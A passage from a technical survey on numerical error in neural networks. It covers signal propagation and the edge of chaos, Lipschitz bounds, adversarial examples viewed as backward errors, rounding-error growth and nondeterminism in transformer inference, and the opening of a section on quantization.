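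Other work supports this. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found in 2019 that the average number of pieces in a randomly initialised network depends on its total number of neurons, not its depth, and that training changes this little. Their argument does not involve rounding. In *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), Qi, Wei and colleagues counted the regions of small trained networks exactly. When they made the task harder by adding randomly labelled points, the networks had fewer regions, sometimes too few to separate the classes.

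Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, avoided the problem by restricting the weights. In their networks each layer computes a tent whose peak can move left or right during training. Every position of the peaks gives 2ᵐ pieces for m layers, so gradient descent cannot destroy them. After this stage, ordinary training adjusts all the weights. They compared the method with standard training on networks with five hidden layers of four neurons, and report the lowest mean squared error of 30 runs:

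| Target | Standard training | Tent-based start |
|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| x¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| sin x | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| tanh 3x | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

For comparison, joining evenly spaced points on x³ with straight lines gives a mean squared error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ with 8 pieces and 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ with 32. The best standard network was about as accurate as the 8-piece approximation, and the best tent-based network was slightly more accurate than the 32-piece one. About half of the standard networks failed completely because a whole layer went dead.

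The advantage didn't carry over to image classification. When Milkert and colleagues replaced the final layers of an ImageNet classifier with tent-based ones, accuracy rose faster at first but ended about the same. Classification may not need such precise functions, since only the top class counts.

### Approximation with finite precision

Low-precision weights are less of an obstacle in a deep network than in a shallow one. In *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks*, Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei (2024) consider weights with b binary digits after the point, in otherwise exact arithmetic. If the input is 1, each layer can add b digits, so after L layers the output is a multiple of 2^(−Lb). If the target is a constant midway between two multiples, the error is at least half the distance between them. With two-digit weights, this minimum error is 0.125 for one layer and about 0.0000005 for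 ten. They also show how to convert a network with precise weights into a deeper one that computes the same function with coarser weights.

Networks can also approximate functions well when their computations are rounded. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that for inputs between −1 and 1, a network running in floating point can return the correctly rounded value of any real function. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) extends exact representation to hardware that adds numbers in any order and computes activation functions with small errors. Both results show that such networks exist, but finding one from data can be much harder.

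Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, use composition to show how hard it can be to learn a network from samples. They apply tanh repeatedly to build networks whose output is a narrow bump, with tails so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Samples that miss the bump are identical to those from a network that outputs zero everywhere. In one example, the networks have 15 inputs, 12 layers, 45 neurons per layer and weights of at most 2, and the computer rounds values below 10⁻⁶⁹ to zero. Even with 10⁷¹ samples, no method can guarantee a maximum error below 0.49 for every such network.

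## Small input changes in random, trained and attacked networks

Suppose every layer of a network computes exactly, but the input is slightly wrong, perhaps from camera noise. All local errors are then zero, and the recurrence from the first section reduces to the initial error times the amplification factors of all the layers. For a network with random weights, a short calculation gives the average factor. In a trained network, the factor depends strongly on the direction of the input change, and an attacker can search for the direction that amplifies it most.

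### The average factor of a random layer

Training usually starts from random weights. Take a layer with N inputs and N outputs that computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + bᵢ

where the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/N. The division by N keeps the outputs at a similar size whatever the layer's width. The number σ² is the *weight variance*.

If a second input differs from x by a small vector δ, the bias cancels and output i changes by about Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ′(xⱼ) δⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Squaring this sum produces products of two weights. Products of different weights average zero, and each squared weight averages σ²/N, so the average squared change in one output is

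(σ²/N) Σⱼ φ′(xⱼ)² δⱼ²

Adding up the N outputs cancels the 1/N. In a wide layer the slopes are unrelated to the direction of a random δ, so their average can stand in for the individual values. On average, the layer therefore multiplies the squared distance between the two inputs by

χ = σ² × (mean squared slope)

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived this factor for general activation functions. ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. In a random layer each occurs half the time, so the mean squared slope is 1/2 and χ is half the weight variance. Over 50 layers this gives:

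| Weight variance | Factor per layer (squared distance) | Squared distance after 50 layers | Distance after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | 117 | 10.8 |

A weight variance of 2.0, called *He initialisation*, is the standard choice for ReLU networks. At 2.2 the difference between two inputs grows, but so do the vectors themselves. Without biases, each ReLU layer multiplies the squared length of a vector by half the weight variance, the same factor as for the squared difference. Two inputs that differ by 1% therefore still differ by about 1% after 50 layers at all three settings. Only the overall scale changes, which can still make training fail.

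### Order, chaos and the boundary between them

The activation function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the signal cannot grow indefinitely. Poole and colleagues showed that the signal's length settles at a fixed value, often within four layers. After that, χ is the same in every layer and depends on the variances of the weights and biases.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*, where any two inputs move closer together until they are indistinguishable in the deep layers. If χ is above 1, it is in the *chaotic phase*, where nearby inputs separate. The separation eventually stops because the values are bounded, as in the Lorenz system. The two vectors end up with a fixed correlation however similar the inputs were, so this phase also loses information about their similarity. Information persists through the most layers when χ equals 1, a boundary called the *edge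 of chaos*. With a bias variance of 0.09, a wide tanh network reaches this boundary at a weight variance of 1.95.

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how many layers information about the input survives. In the ordered phase, the gap between two inputs' correlation and its limiting value shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers. This *depth scale* is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the boundary with the chaotic phase. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the same factor χ at each layer, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

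Schoenholz and colleagues then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training succeeded up to a depth of about six depth scales, which would be 57 layers for χ = 0.9. They had no explanation for the number six. They also tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout adds a new local error at every layer because two copies of the same input pass through different sets of neurons. With dropout, no choice of weights gives an infinite depth scale. Switching off 1% of the neurons limited training to about 100 layers.

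The formula for χ gives an average over many random networks, and a typical network of limited width falls below it. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) explains why with an example in which each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over all networks stays at 1 because a few networks have many factors of 1.1. A typical network has about equal numbers of each factor, and each pair multiplies to 0.99, so its squared distance falls to 0.78 after 50 layers.

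For ReLU, this effect lowers the average logarithm of the squared distance by about 2.5/N per layer, where N is the number of neurons per layer. With 100 neurons per layer and a weight variance of 2.0, a typical network retains about 29% of the squared distance after 50 layers. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) recommends scaling the weights so that the average logarithm is zero. Caesar's correction for tanh networks does much the same. In networks with 64 neurons per layer, the median squared gradient fell to 8% of its original value over 96 layers at the infinite-width boundary, but to 83% at the corrected boundary.

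### What residual connections and normalisation change

If a random layer adds its result to its input, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + χ, which is above 1 for any weights. With χ = 1, the squared distance doubles at every layer and reaches about 10¹⁵ times its initial value after 50 layers.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length, slows this growth. In most transformers, each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. All updates then have about the same size, while the stream keeps getting longer. Suppose the stream starts with a squared length of 1 and each layer adds 1. Before layer k the squared length is k, so normalising divides the squared difference by k, and the layer multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 1/k instead of 2. Over 50 layers the product is

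2 × 3/2 × 4/3 × … × 51/50 = 51

The stream's own squared length has also grown 51-fold, so the relative difference is unchanged.

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) derived this kind of growth, proportional to a power of the depth, for transformers before training, and measurements on deep vision transformers agreed. In some recent designs that replace normalisation with a function similar to tanh, gradients grow faster than any power of the depth but more slowly than an exponential. According to Alekseev, this explains why such models can need more careful tuning. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021) showed that the right combination of normalisation and residual connections puts a network at the boundary for any initial weight variance.

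Transformers can also lose the differences between tokens within one text, because attention mixes the tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, worked out when this happens in untrained transformers. If the query and key weights start out small, each token attends almost equally to all the others, so all tokens receive nearly the same average and their vectors become alike. If these weights are too large, each token attends to a few arbitrary others, and training becomes unstable.

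Small initial weights are safe if the residual connections are strong enough to preserve each token's own vector, and deeper models need stronger connections. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer models from two starting points in each of the three regions. The models that started in the two bad regions failed to learn, as the theory predicted.

### Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants

Training makes the weights far from random, so χ no longer applies. For any weights, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds how much the network can amplify an input change. The constant is the spectral norm for a weight matrix and 1 for ReLU. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that this bound is quick to compute but usually far too large.

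In a random ReLU network, the product of the layers' spectral norms greatly overestimates the typical growth of a small input change. At a weight variance of 2.0, a large square weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83, so the product over 50 layers is about 4 × 10²², while the average squared distance doesn't change. The difference would grow by the full product only if it left each layer pointing exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU left all of it intact. The gap resembles the one between worst-case and typical growth in Gaussian elimination.

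Training can widen it, as in the Pythia language models discussed earlier, where the layers' most stretched directions became less aligned. The measurements in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* allow a comparison for the 12-layer Pythia-160M. They describe small changes near eight real prompts:

| | Largest stretch of the whole network | Product of the layers' largest stretches |
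|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 220 | about 30,000 |
| After training | about 1,000 | roughly 50 trillion |

The value of 1,000 applies only to the most sensitive direction. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compared directions in a language model and found that changes of size 0.1 grew most along the direction with the largest predicted stretch, and much less along directions with a small predicted stretch.

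### Transformers with an enforced bound

Despite its pessimism, a Lipschitz constant can provide a guarantee. If L is the constant of a classifier's scores and the input moves by a distance d, the vector of scores moves by at most Ld. The difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2 Ld, so the top class stays the same as long as

d < margin / (√2 L)

With a margin of 2 and L = 10, no input change smaller than 0.14 can alter the answer. Dividing all the scores by 10 would reduce L to 1 but also shrink the margin to 0.2, so the guaranteed distance would stay the same. Brau and colleagues stress that an answer guaranteed to be stable can still be wrong.

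Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) points out. Its scores are products of two vectors that both depend on the input, so larger inputs make it more sensitive. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, therefore changed the architecture. They scaled the attention scores down further and removed normalisation. For a network of N layers, they also replaced each residual connection x + f(x) with a weighted average:

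((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) f(x)

The ordinary version can double a difference between inputs even if f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the average cannot enlarge it. The norm of each weight matrix was also limited after every training step.

They tested this on language models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation | Training tokens |
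|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

Enforcing a bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The model that matched the standard one needed four times as much training data, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee. Its true sensitivity is probably far lower. Newhouse and colleagues cite its small activations as a sign that it operates far from the worst case, although the size of activations doesn't show how strongly they react to changes. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost by requiring a small *provable* bound, but a model could be fairly insensitive in practice without one.

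Lowering the bound reduced accuracy less on easier tasks. Two small networks for CIFAR-10 both reached 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,619. On images deliberately altered to cause mistakes, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy.

### Adversarial examples as backward errors

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed very slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Two research groups independently found in 2013 that neural networks are vulnerable to such changes. One group multiplied the layers' Lipschitz constants and got very large numbers, which suggested that small changes could grow greatly as they pass through the layers.

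Random noise rarely changes a network's decision when it is the same size as a successful attack. In n dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any given direction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if a single direction controls the decision, random noise must be about 28 times as large as a change aimed along that direction to have the same effect. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the ratio is almost 400. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the worst direction.

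In 2021 Théo Beuzeville and colleagues applied the idea of backward error to classifiers. They took a wrong label, rather than a rounded result, as the given answer and asked how far the input must move before the network outputs that label.

A small backward error is reassuring for a rounded result, but for a wrong label it means that the network gives that label to almost the same image. A robust classifier therefore needs large backward errors for all wrong labels. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* that calculating such an error exactly amounts to finding the best possible attack. Researchers generally work with estimates for this reason.

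The result also depends on how one measures the change. In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) measured the change in each pixel relative to its original value, so blank pixels had to stay blank and only the darkness of the ink could vary. (This is Desmond Higham, not the Nicholas Higham of the earlier sections.) In one example, a network that had correctly classified a handwritten 7 classified it as an 8 after such a change. The altered digit looks as if it were written with a blotchy pen, whereas a method that limited only the total change left visible smears on the background.

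Beerens and Higham also tested the condition number as a warning sign. Networks with a higher condition number typically gave a wrong answer after smaller changes. This is consistent with the rule that conditioning belongs to the problem and not to the method, because the function that the network has learned has its own conditioning, separate from that of the function people want. A person sees a 7 in both images, so recognising the digit is not a sensitive problem at that point, but the network's function is sensitive there even in exact arithmetic. In the terms of the first section, adversarial examples are a failure of approximation, and more precise arithmetic would not remove them.

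### Why a classifier has to stretch some differences

Amplification factors below 1 shrink earlier errors, but a classifier with such factors everywhere would lose the differences between classes along with the noise, as a network in the ordered phase does.

The guarantee above also shows how much stretching a classifier needs. Suppose two inputs from different classes lie 0.1 apart and the network classifies both correctly with a margin of 1. The difference between the two class scores is 1 at one input and −1 at the other, so √2 × L × 0.1 must be at least 2, and L must be at least 14. With L = 1, the margins could be no larger than about 0.07. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which tight Lipschitz limits suppress sharp boundaries between classes and often reduce accuracy. Stretching also lets a network compute complicated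 functions. Poole and colleagues found that when a circle of inputs passes through a random network in the chaotic phase, its curvature grows exponentially with depth.

Ideally, a classifier would shrink input differences that don't matter, such as camera noise, and stretch those that separate the classes. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) mapped this stretching in small trained classifiers with two-dimensional inputs. In narrow networks, it was greatest along the lines where the predicted class changed.

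This pattern is not universal. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, analysed two classes whose inputs form round, normally distributed clouds. The ideal score changes fastest at the boundary between the classes if training minimises squared error, but at the same rate everywhere if it minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The boundary is the same in both cases. With three or more classes, the predicted probabilities can be less sensitive at a boundary than on either side of it. Panahi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small network so that its hidden layers stretched differences mainly near the boundary, and its accuracy hardly changed.

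## Rounding errors inside a language model

A language model's input tokens are exact, but on real hardware every layer adds a rounding error, which later layers can amplify. The error in the final token scores is usually small. However, the model has to pick a single token from those scores, so even a tiny error can change which token it picks and the text that follows.

### A calculation for twelve layers

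*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives numbers simple enough to check by hand. The paper describes a system that lets a company prove it ran the model it advertises, without revealing the weights. The cryptography cannot handle exponentials and similar functions directly, so the system replaces them with lookup tables. This introduces approximation errors rather than floating-point rounding errors, but the same recurrence applies to both.

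Wang's limit on the local error has three parts: 0.00003 for the resolution of the stored numbers, 0.000025 for interpolating between table entries and up to 0.0001 for inputs outside the table's range. Together they come to about 0.00015. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, Wang measured an amplification factor of about 1.05 per layer. The bound after 12 layers is therefore

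0.00015 × (1.05¹² − 1)/0.05 ≈ 0.0024

This is 16 times the local error, compared with 12 times if the layers passed errors on unchanged. An input error of 0.00015 raises the bound to 0.0027. Wang states 0.0035, which is more than the paper's formula gives for these values. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because the tables changed the model's perplexity (a measure of how well it predicts text) by less than one part in 10,000.

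Some of the errors also cancel. In another 12-layer model, using the tables in all 12 layers instead of one raised the typical error from 0.00005 to 0.00014. This increase is less than threefold, smaller than even the 3.5-fold increase predicted by the square-root rule.

### An error bound for a whole transformer

The factor of 1.05 was measured on ordinary text, so it may not hold for other inputs. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead derived a bound from the weights.

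Each transformer layer consists of two blocks that read from the residual stream and add to it: an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Let Eₘ be the largest error in any entry of the stream after m blocks. If one ignores products of rounding errors, which are tiny, then

Eₘ ≤ αₘ Eₘ₋₁ + βₘ

This is the recurrence from the first section, with a separate amplification factor and local error for each block. The local error βₘ covers the rounding inside the block and the rounding of the stream when the program stores it again. The amplification factor has the form

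αₘ = 1 + K/m^g

The 1 comes from the residual connection, which passes the old error on unchanged. The second term is the block's response to that error, and K is larger for larger weights. The division by m^g comes from normalisation, which reduces the effect of a given error as the stream vector gets longer. Budzinskiy and colleagues assume that the vector's length after m blocks is at least proportional to m^g, where g is between 0 and 1.

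The exponent g makes an enormous difference. Take K = 1 and a model with 48 layers, which has 96 blocks. An error from the first block can grow by these factors before it reaches the output:

| Length of the residual stream | Amplification factor of block m | Largest total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (g = 0) | 2 | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Proportional to √m (g = 1/2) | 1 + 1/√m | 5 million |
| Proportional to m (g = 1) | 1 + 1/m | 48.5 |

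For M blocks, the limit on the growth is e^(KM) in the first case, which is exponential in depth. In the second case it is e^(2K√M), which rises more slowly than any exponential, and in the third it is M^K, a power of the depth. Budzinskiy and colleagues describe g = 1/2 as typical of models early in training. When g = 1, the blocks keep pushing the stream in the same direction.

In an earlier calculation for a stream whose length grows like √m, the distance grew far less than in the worst case, with its square increasing by a factor of 51 over 50 layers. That calculation averaged over random weights, so the difference each block added was typically at right angles to the existing one, and their squared lengths added. The worst case assumes that the two differences always point the same way.

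### Smaller weights and a shorter stream

As a precaution, GPT-2's developers multiplied the matrices that write to the residual stream by 1/√(2L) before training, where L is the number of layers and 2L the number of blocks. Most language models now do the same. For 96 blocks, the factor is about 0.1. If the stream's length stays the same, K falls from 1 to 0.1, and the table's figure of 5 million falls to about 6. In general, the scaling cancels the √M in the exponent, so with g = 1/2 the amplification no longer grows with depth.

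A factor of 1/(2L) would limit the amplification for every value of g, but developers avoid weights that small because they make training harder. With g = 1, the error bound grows at least with the square of the depth, whatever the scaling. Each block rounds a longer stream than the one before, so the local errors also keep growing.

If smaller weights make every block add a tenth as much to the stream, the stream may also end up a tenth as long. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which cancels the benefit of the smaller weights. K stays the same, and the error shrinks only in proportion to the stream. Scaling down the weights therefore improves relative accuracy only if it also changes how the stream grows.

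### What happens in GPT-2 XL

Budzinskiy and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, using both its trained weights and random weights with the usual scaling. They ran the model in fp32 on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens and treated an fp64 run as exact.

The bounds were useless as numerical limits. Even in the random model, the weights made K much larger than 1. The relevant products of weight norms were 30 to 100 times larger in the trained model than in the random one.

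The theory did better at predicting the form of the growth, at least for random weights, where the error grew more slowly than exponentially, as predicted. Over m blocks, the measured error grew as an exponential of m^0.24, more slowly than the bound, which grew as an exponential of m^0.4. If the constant in both exponents were 1, the error would grow by a factor of about 20 over 96 blocks, and the bound by a factor of about 500.

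In the trained model, the error grew slowly but exponentially with depth, although the theory predicted growth as a power of the depth. Budzinskiy and colleagues suspect this is because the theorem assumes identical blocks, while trained weights differ in size from block to block.

They also multiplied the matrices that write to the stream by various constants. In the random model, the error changed in proportion to the constant and the relative error stayed the same, as expected from the argument about the shorter stream. In the trained model, raising the constant from 2 to 5 changed both the stream's growth pattern and the relative error. Beyond 5, the error was again proportional to the constant.

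Long prompts cause fewer rounding problems than a worst-case analysis suggests. Attention adds up one term per earlier token, so the usual error bound grows with the length of the text. But trained models tend to put most of the weight on a few tokens, often the first ones. Most of the other terms are too small to change the running total, and losing them does little harm if their combined weight is small. Budzinskiy and colleagues proved a bound that depends on the number of terms large enough to change the total. Their limit on how strongly attention amplifies an existing error doesn't depend on the length of the text.

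### Backward errors and selective precision

In Gaussian elimination, Wilkinson avoided a huge product of worst-case factors by working with backward errors. Beuzeville and colleagues did the same for feed-forward networks without attention. They proved that the rounded output is exactly what the network would produce with slightly different weights. In each layer, the largest relative change to a weight is about

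(n + ℓ/κ)u

Here n is the number of inputs to each neuron, ℓu is the largest relative error in computing the activation function, and κ is the activation function's condition number. No factor carries over from one layer to the next. Unlike in the first section's example, backward errors can pass from one step to another here, because the analysis allows changes to the weights of every layer as well as to the network's input.

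For a layer with 4,096 inputs in fp32, the first term allows a relative change of up to 0.00024. If the rounding errors have random signs, √n replaces n and the change is typically about 0.000004. If the weights also average zero, as they roughly do in many trained networks, the limit is only a few times u, whatever the value of n. To get the error in the output, one still has to multiply by the condition number of the whole network, which measures its sensitivity and depends on the weights.

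El Arar and colleagues use the forward error to decide which numbers need more precision. Their method first computes a layer in an 8-bit format. It then estimates a condition number for each neuron and recomputes only the most sensitive ones with 16-bit sums. An exact estimate would take as much computation as running the layer again, so the method looks for weighted sums close to zero instead. The total size of the terms varies little between neurons, so a sum close to zero is a good sign that its terms nearly cancel. With ReLU, negative sums need no correction, because the output is zero either way.

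The method saves compute only if few neurons need a second calculation. If the 8-bit calculation takes half as much compute as the 16-bit one, for example, fewer than half of the neurons can be recalculated before the saving disappears. In simulations with networks of three to eight layers on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, the method often gave better accuracy for the compute it used than a single precision throughout. Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues later adapted the idea to transformers in *LAMP*.

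The two analyses lead to opposite recommendations for the flat parts of tanh, where κ is close to zero. Beuzeville and colleagues recommend more precision there, because a tiny rounding of the output corresponds to a large change in the input. El arar and colleagues' method uses less precision for the weighted sum, because the flat function removes most of the sum's error. The second argument matters more to users of a model, who see only its outputs.

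### From a small error to a different token

Users who want repeatable answers usually set a language model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always choose the token with the highest score. A rounding error then changes the choice only if it closes the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores. An error that shifts both scores equally leaves that gap unchanged.

Once one token differs, the two runs continue from different texts. Their inputs now differ by a whole token rather than a rounding error, so the texts usually diverge permanently, though they may still reach the same conclusion.

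Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, measured both stages. To isolate the numerical error, they fed low-precision runs the same tokens as an fp32 run, regardless of which tokens the low-precision runs would have generated. The error in each layer then came from new rounding, errors from earlier layers, and errors in the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. The last source, which is absent from a simple chain of layers, arises because attention carries errors from one token to another.

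In Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error grew exponentially with depth, much like the error in the trained GPT-2 XL. On medical exam questions, answers rarely changed when the error in the final vector was small, but they changed much more often above a certain level. That level isn't a fixed limit for every question, because each token choice has its own margin. The usual error in bfloat16 was far above this level. Even 1% of its mean squared error, which corresponds to a typical error one tenth as large, would have exceeded it.

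### Jumps that look like amplification

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* reports amplification factors in the millions for Llama-3.1-8B, even in fp32. The experiment changed a prompt's input vector in extremely small steps and recorded the model's final vector after each one. For 100 prompts from each of two collections, the median change per step was exactly zero because most steps were small enough to be lost in rounding. Occasionally, a step changed how a number rounded, which changed later roundings and caused a jump in the final vector.

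The paper divides each change by the length of the step, which gives averages of 3.8 million and 8.8 million for the two collections. But the size of such a jump depends on the rounding errors inside the model and very little on the length of the step. A jump of 0.0001 gives a ratio of 1 million after a step of 10⁻¹⁰ and 100 million after a step of 10⁻¹². The paper itself points out that a tiny step produces a huge ratio even when the absolute change is small.

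If a layer really amplifies small differences by a factor of 10, halving the input change also halves the output change. The response should also depend on the direction of the change, as it did for the changes of size 0.1 described earlier. For changes of size 10⁻¹⁰, nearly all directions gave the same response, as expected if rounding noise had obscured the original difference. The large ratios are therefore not evidence that the model would amplify an ordinary error a million times.

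The jumps were also small compared with the margins. The largest change in the final vector was 0.0001 for one collection and 0.015 for the other. The average logit margins were 0.62 and 0.54, and they hardly changed.

Even such jumps, however, decide the outcome when two tokens are nearly tied, so rounding effectively picks the token at random. The researchers took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its input vector until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then shifted the vector by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions and mapped which token scored higher. The higher-scoring token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the map contained roughly 800 separate patches.

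### Why identical requests get different answers

A computer that repeats exactly the same operations makes the same rounding errors, so two runs can differ only if the calculation changes. The most common change is the order of addition. In bfloat16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) is 258.

A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, sums the parts in parallel and then combines the results. The best split depends on the type of chip and on how many requests the server is handling together. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order than a quiet one, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

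These differences start out extremely small. Zhu and colleagues examined the machine instructions of the programs that run each operation and found that most of these programs calculate in fp32, even in a model that nominally uses bfloat16. The main loss of precision comes when each program rounds its result to 16 bits before passing it to the next.

Suppose adding the same numbers in two different orders gives results just above 1 that differ by one part in a million. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so about one such pair of results in 8,000 will round to different values. The stored values then differ by 0.0078, which is thousands of times the original difference. A layer of a large model stores thousands of numbers for every token, so this happens often.

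Zhu and colleagues confirmed the role of storage by running a model entirely in fp32 and explicitly rounding the results wherever one program passes them to another. Keeping more bits at those points was enough to make changed answers rarer. They conclude that the problem lies in storage, not arithmetic. Storage does cause most of the error, but a difference in the arithmetic is also necessary, because without one both runs would round every number in the same way.

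### How often the output changes

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model was asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but they led to different continuations.

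Models that reason at length before answering have many more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran such models with different types and numbers of graphics processors and different batch sizes. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the model always chose the most probable token.

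Zhu and colleagues compared number formats on 4,500 medical, legal and financial problems. They used five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and three types of processor, and counted how many answers differed from those of an fp32 run on an NVIDIA H100. TF32 in this table has about the precision of fp16 and the range of fp32, and HEAL is their own method:

| Arithmetic | Changed answers, range over five models | Time per token, Qwen3-14B on an H100 |
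|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8.0–16.5% | 42 ms |
| fp16 | 3.8–6.0% | – |
| TF32 | 2.0–3.8% | 115 ms |
| fp32 | 0.00–0.01% | 547 ms |
| HEAL | 0.06–0.10% | 92 ms |

Fp16 has three more significant bits than bfloat16, so its largest possible rounding error is an eighth as large. The typical error in the final vector was five to seven times smaller, close to the expected factor of eight. The number of changed answers fell by only about half in most of the models, possibly because a long answer contains so many close choices between tokens that even the smaller errors often make the texts diverge somewhere.

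### What repeatable answers cost

One remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant programs to do this, and all 1,000 answers to the Feynman request were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order took about 1.6 times as long as the usual one. Every run now makes the same rounding errors, though they are no smaller than before. Zhu and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't carry over to a different type of processor, which may have different instructions and split its sums differently.

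The alternative is to make the errors so small that they rarely close the margin between the two highest-scoring tokens. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to fp32 just before each calculation. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, this method almost eliminated changed answers but made the models 4 to 13 times slower, because the fastest circuits on these processors accept only 16-bit inputs. The stored keys and values of earlier tokens also take twice as much memory.

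HEAL gets most of the benefit of higher precision on 16-bit hardware. It splits each number that enters a matrix multiplication into a 16-bit main part and a 16-bit remainder, multiplies both by the weights and adds the results. It stores keys and values as 16-bit integers with a shared scale. Floating-point formats use several bits to cover a wider range than is necessary for these numbers, and integers can use those bits for precision. Models using HEAL still took 70% to 120% longer per token than they did in bfloat16.

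Raising the precision of only the one or two layers that contribute most to the error isn't enough, because the remaining layers still produce too much error, though it would take less computation. Zhu and colleagues found that only the early layers could stay in lower precision without changing many more answers.

### Changed answers and worse answers

All these counts compare one run with another, not with the correct answers. The fp32 run can also be wrong, so a changed answer may be better, worse or just as wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that removing most of the rounding error did not systematically change accuracy.

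Suppose 8% of 4,500 answers change, or 360 answers, and each change is equally likely to gain or lose a correct answer. The gains and losses mostly cancel, so the number of correct answers typically shifts by about 19, or 0.4 percentage points. On a test with 30 problems, one more or one fewer correct answer shifts the score by 3.3 points. A small difference between two models on a short test may therefore come from the hardware or the batch size.

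Even when rounding errors leave a model's average accuracy unchanged, they can cause problems for individual users, such as a hospital that gets two different diagnoses from the same patient's record. The disagreement is useful, though, because it shows that at least one of the model's choices was close to a tie. Repeatable arithmetic would hide this without making the diagnosis more reliable.

Biased rounding errors can also make answers worse on average, as in the models with recurrent layers that lost accuracy when they stored their state in bfloat16. Two runs that both use bfloat16 have the same bias, so comparing them would not reveal the loss. Detecting it requires comparing accuracy across formats on a test with known answers and enough questions to average out the random changes.

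## Models stored in three or four bits

Developers often store each weight of a large language model in only four bits, and sometimes in three, so that the model can run on smaller or fewer chips. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and a little over 7 in a 4-bit one. This rounding, called *quantization*, can change a weight by 10% or more, while rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most 0.4%. This section covers weight-only quantization, which rounds the weights of a finished model but keeps the vectors that pass between layers in a more precise format.

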